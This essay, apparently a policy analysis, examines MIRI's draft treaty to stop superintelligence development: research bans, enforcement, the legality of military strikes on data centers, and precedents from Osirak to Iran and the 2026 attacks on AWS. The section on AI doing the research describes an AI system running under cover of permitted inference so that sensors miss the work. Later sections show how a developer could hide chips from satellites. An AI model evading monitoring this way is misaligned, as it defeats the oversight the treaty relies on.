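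Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take about 20 interviews each working day, which two large governments could easily manage. Interviewing 70,000 would take about 280 a day, which is expensive but possible. Nobody could interview tens of millions a year. Covering only the smaller groups is reasonable if the danger comes from people who already know how to build frontier models. It is less reassuring if the ban lasts for decades, because new students would learn the subject without ever having worked at a leading company. Scher and colleagues admit that a project on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware.

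The draft lets each country set its own penalties but requires them to be severe enough to deter. In a footnote, it suggests that governments explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth" as a crime against humanity. Crimes against humanity now include murder, enslavement and similar acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Extending the category to research would raise a question of intent, since many people who want to build superintelligence believe it would benefit everyone. If courts also adopted the draft's presumption about unauthorized training runs, a scientist who trained an oversized medical model could be charged with a crime against humanity.

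### How well have earlier controls worked?

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher says the historical precedents show that governments have done similar things before, but not that doing them again would be easy.

The closest legal model is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made all data on making atomic weapons and their fuel secret by default, until a new commission decided that publication was safe. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule covers even what a private citizen works out alone. Courts have not settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

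The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, three years after the US Atomic Energy Act, partly with the help of spies. Secrecy may well have made bombs harder to build for countries without a spy network. But building a bomb also requires scarce nuclear fuel. An algorithm that can run on a small cluster requires nothing that scarce, so a leak would do more damage. AI research is also much more open to begin with, and many of its central methods are already published.

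Governments can also pay researchers to do something else. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. Many had lost their funding when the Soviet Union collapsed, so even modest pay attracted them. Leading AI researchers earn a great deal, so a government that banned their work would have to offer far more or depend mostly on penalties. Still, keeping a few thousand people in well-paid jobs would cost little compared with what the industry spends on data centers.

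The Soviet biological weapons program is a more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian work. In 1979, anthrax that leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

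The convention had no inspectors, while the MIRI draft provides for interviews, auditors and visits to suspected sites. Pasechnik's defection also supports the draft's promise of asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence community to notice a large secret effort with many researchers, but the Soviet program hid its true size for well over a decade. A secret AI project would be easier to spot if it needed a large data center, but it could be harder to find than a germ laboratory if it needed only talented people and a few chips.

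### Free inquiry and unclear boundaries

Most bans on dangerous technology prohibit making or using something. Article VIII also stops people from publishing and teaching ideas, which is a greater intrusion on free inquiry. It would fall on scientists who mean no harm and whose discoveries might have been useful in medicine or engineering. It would also keep outsiders from checking whether the government had classified something for good reason. (Whether such powers could grow into something like tyranny is a larger question, taken up later.)

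The wording makes this worse, because a researcher has to judge whether an improvement is "significant" or a saving "dramatic", often before running the experiment that would show it. Many advances are also useful well beyond general-purpose AI. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's list took almost no computation to validate, and some were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Someone who sped up a drug discovery model in this way might also have found a better method of training chatbots. The draft is also inconsistent about research on running models. Article VIII mentions only training methods, but its notes say the ban would need to cover advances in inference.

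Alignment research could suffer as well, even though the halt is supposed to give researchers time for it. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more capable too. The CTB can exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but Article VIII contains no general exemption for safety research. A cautious university might drop any research close to the boundary of the ban.

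The division could reduce the uncertainty by answering researchers' questions in advance, as the draft proposes. To answer them well, it would need staff who understood the forbidden methods and kept up with new ones, and those staff would know better than almost anyone how to break the ban.

### What if AI does the research?

Interviews and employment records work only if people make the discoveries. An AI system has no employment record, and a company could run thousands of copies of it. If an existing model became good enough at AI research, its owner could run it in a declared data center to search for better algorithms, and the sensors would register only permitted inference. The owner could then test the results on a small cluster that nobody monitors.

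Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software without needing more hardware. If this is possible, limits on hardware would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Nobody knows whether it is, since the need to run experiments might slow the loop down. To enforce a ban on this research, the authorities would have to read what models were working on, much of it confidential, and recognize a breakthrough that no human had yet understood.

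This is why Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can do much of the research. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it necessary because research could still advance AI if only computation were limited. They hope the restrictions will have little effect outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

Scher and colleagues also argue that if research were left unrestricted, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers too, which would be more intrusive than restricting research. They doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. This is a good argument for restricting research early, provided the restrictions work. If small groups or AI systems kept finding better algorithms anyway, governments would have given up a good deal of scientific freedom and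 would still eventually have to decide whether to monitor home computers.

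## When does the draft permit force, and would it be lawful?

MIRI's draft lets a single government decide that it is time to use force, and the legal argument it offers for this is weak. The draft does place some real limits on force, and MIRI presents it as a way to prevent war. MIRI argues that governments that grasp the danger might attack anyone who tries to build superintelligence even without a treaty, so the draft gives them other things to try first.

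### From a complaint to a finding

Suppose that Canada and Brazil have both joined, and Canada comes to suspect that a Brazilian warehouse holds 10,000 undeclared H100s. Article XI sets out what happens next:

1. Canada notifies Brazil, the Director-General and the Executive Council.
2. Brazil acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains itself within 5 days.
3. If Canada is still worried, it can ask the Council to adjudicate, and can request a challenge inspection.
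4. The Council shares what it knows. It can also tell the CTB to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict Brazil's AI work, make Brazil give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, which include military force.

Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives an accused state ten days to explain itself. They halved that to five because AI can move quickly. In five days, 10,000 H100s at half their 16-bit speed could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the Strict Threshold, but they would need about three years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, so five days seems quick enough for a case like this. The ruling may take longer, because Article XI sets no deadline for it and the Council acts by consensus.

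Article XI covers only complaints by one member against another, so a country outside the agreement is not entitled to notice or to five days to explain itself.

### What Article XII allows

A member may take Protective Actions when it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to. The target can be inside the agreement or outside it. The draft gives these examples:

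- cyber operations that sabotage AI development
- intercepting or seizing chip clusters
- military action to disable or destroy AI hardware
- physically disabling facilities that directly support the work.

Article XII doesn't use the word "conventional", though its requirement of proportionality would presumably rule out nuclear weapons. It sets several other limits:

- Force is a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", members first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
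- Members minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- No member may use a Protective Action as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or wider military aims.
- The attacker publishes a statement that explains its purpose, identifies the targets and says what would make it stop.
- The action ends when the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the equipment, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

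These rules would clearly forbid an invasion to replace a hostile government. The emergency exception is much looser, because almost any training run in progress is time-sensitive. A government that learns of a run due to finish in three weeks can truthfully say that sanctions would take months to work.

The clause on civilians also requires less than the laws of war. Those laws require all feasible precautions and prohibit attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, whatever the mission requires. They also treat a commercial data center as a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. An AI company's cluster might not be a lawful target, and other people may depend on the same building. The data centers Iran struck in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 mainly supported civilian services such as banking and healthcare, according to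 Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*.

"Credible evidence" is a low standard for bombing a building, especially when real violations are rare. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 1,000 suspicious buildings, five of which hide an illegal cluster. Their methods flag 95% of the buildings that hide one and 2% of those that don't. They will flag about 25 buildings, and about 20 of those will have no illegal cluster. Inspections could identify which ones, but a non-party has no duty to allow them.

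### One government can act alone

Under Article XII, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions". The state doesn't need a finding by the Council, advice from the CTB or a second government's agreement. If India and Pakistan both joined, India could decide that a Pakistani data center was about to break the ban, bomb it, and publish the required statement. Pakistan would already have promised not to retaliate against a measured action that met the requirements.

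The Council reviews the strike afterwards. If it finds the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for other violations, up to recommending Protective Actions against the attacker. This might discourage a middle power from abusing the rule, but it would discourage the United States and China less, since either could presumably block a finding against itself. The earlier version, *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also required the Council to report its review to a conference of all the members. Scher and colleagues' draft drops that requirement.

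Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they add that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is true, but a treaty can still leave out any approval of such action. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not commit anyone to accept Israel's bombing of a reactor, even though it could not prevent the attack.

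The draft makes a better argument for being open about force. Other agreements often leave the threat unspoken, but an explicit threat is a stronger deterrent, particularly to a government that wrongly thinks superintelligence would benefit it. The draft could be open about force without leaving the decision to one country, for instance by requiring two governments from different alliances to agree on the evidence first. This would cause some delay but probably prevent some mistakes.

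### Leaving without the chips

Article XV of the draft lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, wording that comes from older arms treaties. The member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand its covered chip clusters and chip-making machines over to Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that it is pursuing superintelligence.

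Scher and colleagues say the exit conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They were thinking of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. They cite the UN sanctions that followed as a precedent for acting against a country that has withdrawn. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own powers and did not authorize an attack, so the case only weakly supports letting individual states bomb a former member.

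It would be hard to make a departing superpower follow these rules. American firms hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a president who left in order to race to build superintelligence would not want to give it up. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses, and data centers in third countries that could confiscate the chips. These options would depend less on a departing member's goodwill, but they would also let a rival cripple any hospital or factory that had come to rely on AI.

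### The Charter's ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The Charter's two exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense against an armed attack.

The rule on threats is a problem for a draft that relies on deterrence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that a state may not threaten force when using it would be unlawful. If bombing a holdout would be unlawful, announcing in a treaty that members are ready to do so may be unlawful too.

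The milder measures are easier to defend legally, particularly when taken against a member. When one state breaks an obligation, the states it has wronged may respond by suspending obligations they owe to it. Lawyers call this a countermeasure, and it must not involve force.

| Measure | Against a member that broke the agreement | Against a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans, refusing to sell chips | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
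| Freezing state assets | Arguably a lawful countermeasure | Hard to justify without the Security Council |
| Cyber sabotage that damages nothing physical | Arguably a lawful countermeasure | Hard to justify without the Security Council |
| Destroying hardware, by missile or malware | Needs an exception to the ban on force | Needs an exception to the ban on force |

A non-party hasn't broken the agreement, because it never joined. But every state arguably already has a duty to stop people on its territory from doing grave harm to others, so a reckless non-party might still be acting unlawfully. That could permit countermeasures, but not air strikes.

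### Is it self-defense?

Article XII invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII also says that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

Lawyers disagree about how early a state may use force against a threat. Middle East Eye summarizes three positions described by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic. The strictest allows force only after an attack has happened. Another also allows it to prevent an imminent attack. The loosest allows it against a threat further in the future, particularly one to the state's existence. The draft relies on something like the loosest position, which Milanovic says most international lawyers consider "legally untenable". The ICJ's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States leans towards the strictest, although the court said it took no view on imminent attacks.

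The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

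Webster's test requires that an attack be about to start. A long training run doesn't meet it, because finishing the run is not an attack on anyone. The draft uses the word "imminently" about the forbidden work, so a member could strike because a developer was about to start training.

Some lawyers would ask whether a state has reached its last chance to defend itself, even if the attack is far off. Völkerrechtsblog gives two conditions for this: the other side has irrevocably committed itself to attacking, and force is the last feasible way to stop it. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, a strike during training might meet the second condition. The first is much harder to meet, because a company that expects its system to cure diseases has not decided to attack anybody, and neither has its host government.

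Carayannis and Draper, in an article on superintelligence and war, distinguish a state that uses a superintelligence to seek global domination from a superintelligence that goes to war on its own behalf. Article 51 fits the first case fairly well, if there is good evidence of the state's plans. MIRI is mainly worried about the second, in which the builders mean no harm and may be among the victims. Some governments accept self-defense against attackers that are not states, such as terrorist groups, but those groups exist and have intentions before they attack, unlike a superintelligence that has not been built.

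Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has said that a key way to think about it is as a "defensive military coalition". This describes the politics reasonably well, since former rivals would unite against a common danger. It doesn't solve the legal problem, because collective self-defense also requires an armed attack against at least one of the countries being defended.

### Osirak in 1981 and Iran in 2025

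States have already argued about whether they may bomb a dangerous technology before anyone uses it. On 7 June 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, saying the reactor would produce nuclear bombs. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international safeguards, but imposed no sanctions.

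Yudkowsky cited Osirak as a precedent for his proposal, and it shows that a government might carry out such a strike. As a legal precedent, it counts against him. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, explained the American vote to condemn the strike on the narrow ground that Israel had broken the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. A coalition that had spent years on diplomacy and sanctions could use her reasoning to argue that its case was different.

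Scher and colleagues also cite Israel's strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, which began on 13 June 2025, and those by the United States nine days later. *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?* reports that Israel's ambassador to the UN called his country's attack a "preventative strike", a kind of self-defense that most lawyers reject. Both governments relied on Article 51 in letters to the UN. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports criticism that the American letter did not properly establish that an attack was imminent.

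Lawyers defended the strikes on several grounds. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* holds that Israel was lawfully responding to an imminent attack. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that Israel could reasonably see the raid as its last feasible opportunity to defend itself, because it could hardly do so once an Iranian nuclear weapon was in service. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* defends the American strikes as help for an ally in an armed conflict already under way.

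The critics seem to have the better case under current law. Milanovic called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal", and another Lieber Institute article, *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), also concludes that the strikes did not qualify as self-defense. Völkerrechtsblog found no public evidence that Iran's leaders had committed themselves to a nuclear attack or that Israel had reached its last chance.

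Governments were more forgiving than the lawyers. According to Just Security, the United States, France and Germany were among those that reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defense, whereas the condemnation in 1981 was unanimous. Milanovic notes in Prothom Alo's *Debate rages over legality of Israel's attack on Iran* that such disputes seldom reach a court, and many of the experts quoted there worry that states are implicitly accepting a looser rule. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* says that neither exception in the Charter covered the American operation.

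Even if the rule is loosening, the draft would stretch it further. The defenders of the 2025 strikes could point to Iran's threats to destroy Israel and to years of fighting between Israel and groups that Iran supported. A coalition bombing a data center in a country that had threatened nobody could make neither argument. It would also have to prove that the technology was dangerous, whereas nobody disputes that nuclear weapons are.

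### Can the agreement itself make strikes lawful?

In Article XII the members agree not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocation or aggression, and not to retaliate. This might help justify the use of force between members, because a state can consent to force on its own territory. Members of the African Union, for example, have accepted that the Union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly has to decide on such an intervention, whereas any one member can decide to act under Article XII. Lawyers also dispute whether a government can consent years ahead to an attack that it opposes when it happens.

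International law also has a few peremptory rules, which states cannot set aside by agreement, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them. Scholars who signed a petition published by Völkerrechtsblog call the 2025 strikes aggression. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory rule is void, and the parties can't save it by removing the conflicting clause. A court would probably read Article XII narrowly to avoid that result. Still, Article XII could put the limits on training at legal risk, as well as the air strikes.

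The members' promise doesn't bind a country that never made it. Nor can a non-party act "in violation of" the draft's articles, as Article XII puts it, because they don't bind it either. If members bombed its data center, that would plainly be an armed attack, and its right to defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter would be much clearer than their right to strike.

The Security Council could solve this problem. It can authorize force against any threat to the peace without waiting for an armed attack, and its decisions bind UN members even if they have signed no other agreement, but any permanent member can veto them. Iranians.global attributes to Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, the argument that anyone with a good case for preventive action should take it to the Council, and that if the Council refuses, there will by definition be time to try persuasion, deterrence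 and containment. This argument is persuasive for a country years away from a bomb, but less so if a dangerous training run would finish next month.

A coalition might instead plead necessity, a defense for a state that breaks a rule because it has no other way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The usual example is Britain's 1967 bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked oil tanker in international waters, to limit an oil spill. The ship was a hazard rather than an attacker, so it resembles a runaway AI more closely than an army would. But necessity can't excuse a breach of a peremptory rule, and bombing an abandoned wreck at sea is far less serious than bombing another country.

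### Should irreversible harm change the rule?

Karnavas, in *The Israeli Strike on Iran*, asks whether international law can reasonably make states wait for a nuclear detonation before they act. The problem is more serious for superintelligence, because a country can survive a nuclear attack and respond to it, but nobody would be left to respond to human extinction. Webster's test makes sense when the victim can see an attack coming and still has time to respond. If the only chance to act comes months before any visible threat, obeying the test could mean giving up self-defense altogether.

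The objection is that almost any government can describe a rival's technology as a threat of irreversible harm. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, calls missile and bomb attacks the final and most dangerous American option if China gets ahead in the race to AGI. The article also raises the question of whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers to protect itself. If the threat of irreversible harm were enough to justify force, it would be hard to deny China that justification, and each side could claim that it had to strike first.

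Supporters of the draft can reply that its members have stopped their own projects, so a country still racing to build superintelligence could not invoke the same right. That would be a real restriction if the law adopted it, but it would not prevent attacks based on bad evidence. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programs that turned out not to exist, after much more public argument than Article XII requires.

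The case for a looser test, like the wider case for force, depends on how sure people are of the danger. As long as experts disagree about how likely that danger is and there is no agreed way to recognize a dangerous system, a looser test would mostly let the most frightened or most opportunistic government decide when to use force.

Lawyers can work on AI regulation without settling that dispute. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to technology executives' warnings. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under Obama. Such regulation could include inspections and limits on training like those in the draft, and states could agree to these without claiming a right to use force.

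Proponents could also drop the appeal to Article 51 and admit that a strike might be illegal. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's authorization, and an independent commission later judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. That position would be closer to Yudkowsky's view, which rests much more on the danger than on the law, but it would give a holdout and its allies less reason to accept the strike.

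## What have attacks on weapons programs and data centers achieved?

No government has publicly admitted attacking a data center to stop a training run, so most of the evidence on whether such strikes work comes from attacks on nuclear programs. Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in 2026, but not to stop anyone from building AI. The attacks on nuclear programs usually destroyed their targets, but it is much harder to say how long they delayed the programs, because nobody knows how fast the programs would have advanced otherwise.

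### Osirak, 1981

Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of Iraq's two French-supplied reactors at Osirak in less than two minutes, before it started operating. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the attack had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the attack caused no substantial delay, because the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb.

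Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Israel estimated that the reactor could make 8 kilograms a year, enough for one weapon in about eight months. The CIA's estimate of 1 kilogram a year implied about five years, and the US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years most likely, even if Iraq evaded every inspection. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from the French technicians who were always on site. By Reiter's account, the work would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as anyone noticed.

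In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later the country was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter dates the weapons effort earlier, to December 1979, when Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb. If he is right, the attack enlarged an existing program. In both accounts, Iraq worked harder on a bomb after the attack and did so out of inspectors' sight.

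Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, has defended the raid by arguing that it kept Iraq from having a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and that sanctions and inspections then kept it from ever getting one. This is fair as a general point, since a delay of a few years can be enough if something else stops the program in that time. But if Reiter is right about the reactor, Israel gained little time by destroying it.

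### Inspections, bombs and an invasion in Iraq

When the Gulf War began, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, but UN inspectors later found more than twenty. Over the next seven years the inspectors dismantled what was left of the nuclear program and supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, although Iraq lied to them and repeatedly obstructed them.

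In December 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed about a hundred targets over four days in Operation Desert Fox. American commanders estimated that this set Iraq's missile program back by a year or two. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for nearly four years. In an opinion article, Braut-Hegghammer calls the air strikes on Iraq between 1991 and 2003 "largely ineffectual".

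Without inspectors, Western governments had to guess what Iraq was doing, and they guessed wrong. The inspectors who returned in November 2002 found no sign of a revived nuclear program, but the United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The war and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians.

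Inspectors disarmed Iraq far more thoroughly than bombing did. But Iraq accepted inspectors in 1991 because it had just lost a war, and it readmitted them in 2002 because an American invasion looked likely. Supporters of the MIRI draft could reasonably say that they hope to use the threat of force in the same way, to get countries to admit inspectors.

### Syria in 2007 and the Stuxnet worm

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The IAEA later judged that it was very likely a nuclear reactor. No public evidence shows that Syria tried to build another. The strike is probably the clearest success on record, but Syria might not have rebuilt anyway. It had depended on North Korean help, and it descended into civil war less than four years later.

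Stuxnet was a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Some American officials estimated that this delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Other experts thought the delay was much shorter, since Iran replaced the machines within months and kept increasing its stock of enriched uranium. The worm also spread to computers outside Natanz, where security researchers found it in 2010. Sabotage like this is much less likely than an air strike to kill anyone, but it works best while the victim thinks ordinary faults are causing the damage.

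*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief also by Braut-Hegghammer, proposes, only as a plausible hypothesis, that a state's response to an attack depends on how advanced its nuclear program is. A state with a small program may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has fully mastered the technology may speed up. A state that has nearly mastered it could do either. Syria had a small program, and she warned that Iran had fully mastered the technology.

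### What happened to Iran's program

The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except a new one at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Trump said Iran's nuclear program had been "obliterated". In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by a few months. A Pentagon spokesman said in July that the delay was probably closer to two years.

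Inspectors used to visit Iranian sites almost every day. They had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb. Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán* (2026) says this could have been enough for about ten bombs. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where the uranium was or whether Iran had diverted any of it. Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

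The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*, but the bombing began that day.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit the same nuclear sites, so they evidently did not think the first strikes had solved the problem. There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb. The strikes probably set back its ability to enrich more uranium, but they left the world knowing much less about the uranium Iran already had.

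Iran also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes, and says it does not have to accept full monitoring while under threat. The MIRI draft could draw the same complaint, because the inspectors' register of every large chip cluster's location would also make a good list of targets. A country that has never joined has no inspectors to expel, so a strike on it would cause less loss of information than the strikes on Iran did.

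### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that several large banks and the ride-hailing firm Careem had disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military, but AWS would not comment on the claim.

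AWS divides each region into physically separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which was more than the system could handle. AWS first said repairs could take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. In April, AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone and went completely offline.

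Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that more than six months after the first attack, AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. AWS was still repairing the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In July, the Revolutionary Guards had claimed that their cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, notes that nobody could independently verify this.

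A few Iranian drones did damage that Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, could not repair in half a year. But they did not stop most of the work done in the data centers. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before April, on AWS's advice. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that customers lost only the data they had not moved in time.

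The UAE has responded to Iranian attacks by rethinking its largest AI project, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed sources who expect a network of sites across the country, with air defenses and some buildings underground. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, which leads the project, says work is progressing as planned. The first gigawatt will apparently still go ahead on the original site, but if the sources are right, one round of strikes pushed a government towards dispersing its data centers and putting some of them underground within about six months.

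### How a data center differs from a reactor

Large data centers are easier targets than most nuclear sites. They are hard to hide, and their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders rather than air attacks, as WTOP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out. Burying a gigawatt data center would protect it from drones, but it would still draw a gigawatt of power and release nearly all of it as heat. An attacker who couldn't reach the chips could try to cut the power, though the same lines might supply homes and hospitals.

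Unlike enriched uranium, an AI model can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save copies of a model as they train it, so a strike might destroy only the work done since the last copy. A developer who expected an attack would keep copies in several places. Bombing the data center after training has finished would not reliably destroy the model, so a strike meant to prevent a dangerous system has to come before training ends.

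AI chips are harder to replace than centrifuges, which helps the attacker. Iran could make its own centrifuges, but very few countries can make frontier AI chips. If the coalition controlled the supply, a small holdout that lost its chips might never get more. Destroying chips would be much less effective against China, which has its own chip industry, unless the coalition bombed the factories too.

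### Would a strike buy months or years?

The delay depends mainly on what the developer has left. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and a strike destroys all of them on day 80. The remaining work is

10 days × 100,000 chips = 1 million chip-days.

If the developer has a recent copy of the model and 20,000 chips elsewhere, it can finish training in another 50 days, so the strike has delayed it by 40 days. With only 1,000 spare chips, it would need nearly three years. If it had no spare chips and couldn't buy any, it could not finish. AWS's customers could move easily because a bank's software needs only a little capacity in another data center, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of spare chips, which few organizations have.

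Better algorithms would gradually make up for the lost chips. If a strike leaves a fraction f of a country's chips, and r is again the factor by which the computation needed falls each year, the remaining chips can do what the full stock could do at the time of the strike after ln(1/f) / ln r years.

| Share of chips destroyed | Years gained if r = 3 | Years gained if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
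| 99% | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 3.9 |

These figures assume that the country gets no new chips and that its algorithms keep improving at the historical rate. A worldwide ban on research would probably slow that improvement and lengthen the delay. Even so, to stop a determined holdout for decades, a coalition would probably have to strike more than once, as the attackers of Iran did within nine months.

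### Would the work go into hiding?

Iraq hid its nuclear program after the strike on Osirak, and inspectors have lost sight of much of Iran's. An AI developer that survived a first strike would have good reason to split its chips among smaller sites. Satellites cannot reliably detect sites with fewer than roughly 10,000 H100s, so a country could try to hide 100,000 of these chips in twenty buildings of 5,000 each. If the buildings could work together at full efficiency, they would in about four months perform as much computation as was used to train Grok 4.

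Chips spread across twenty buildings would probably train a model more slowly than chips in one place, because they need fast connections to each other. The developer would also have to find sites, power and cooling for all twenty buildings without anyone noticing. But if it succeeded, the coalition would need much better intelligence for its second strike than for its first.

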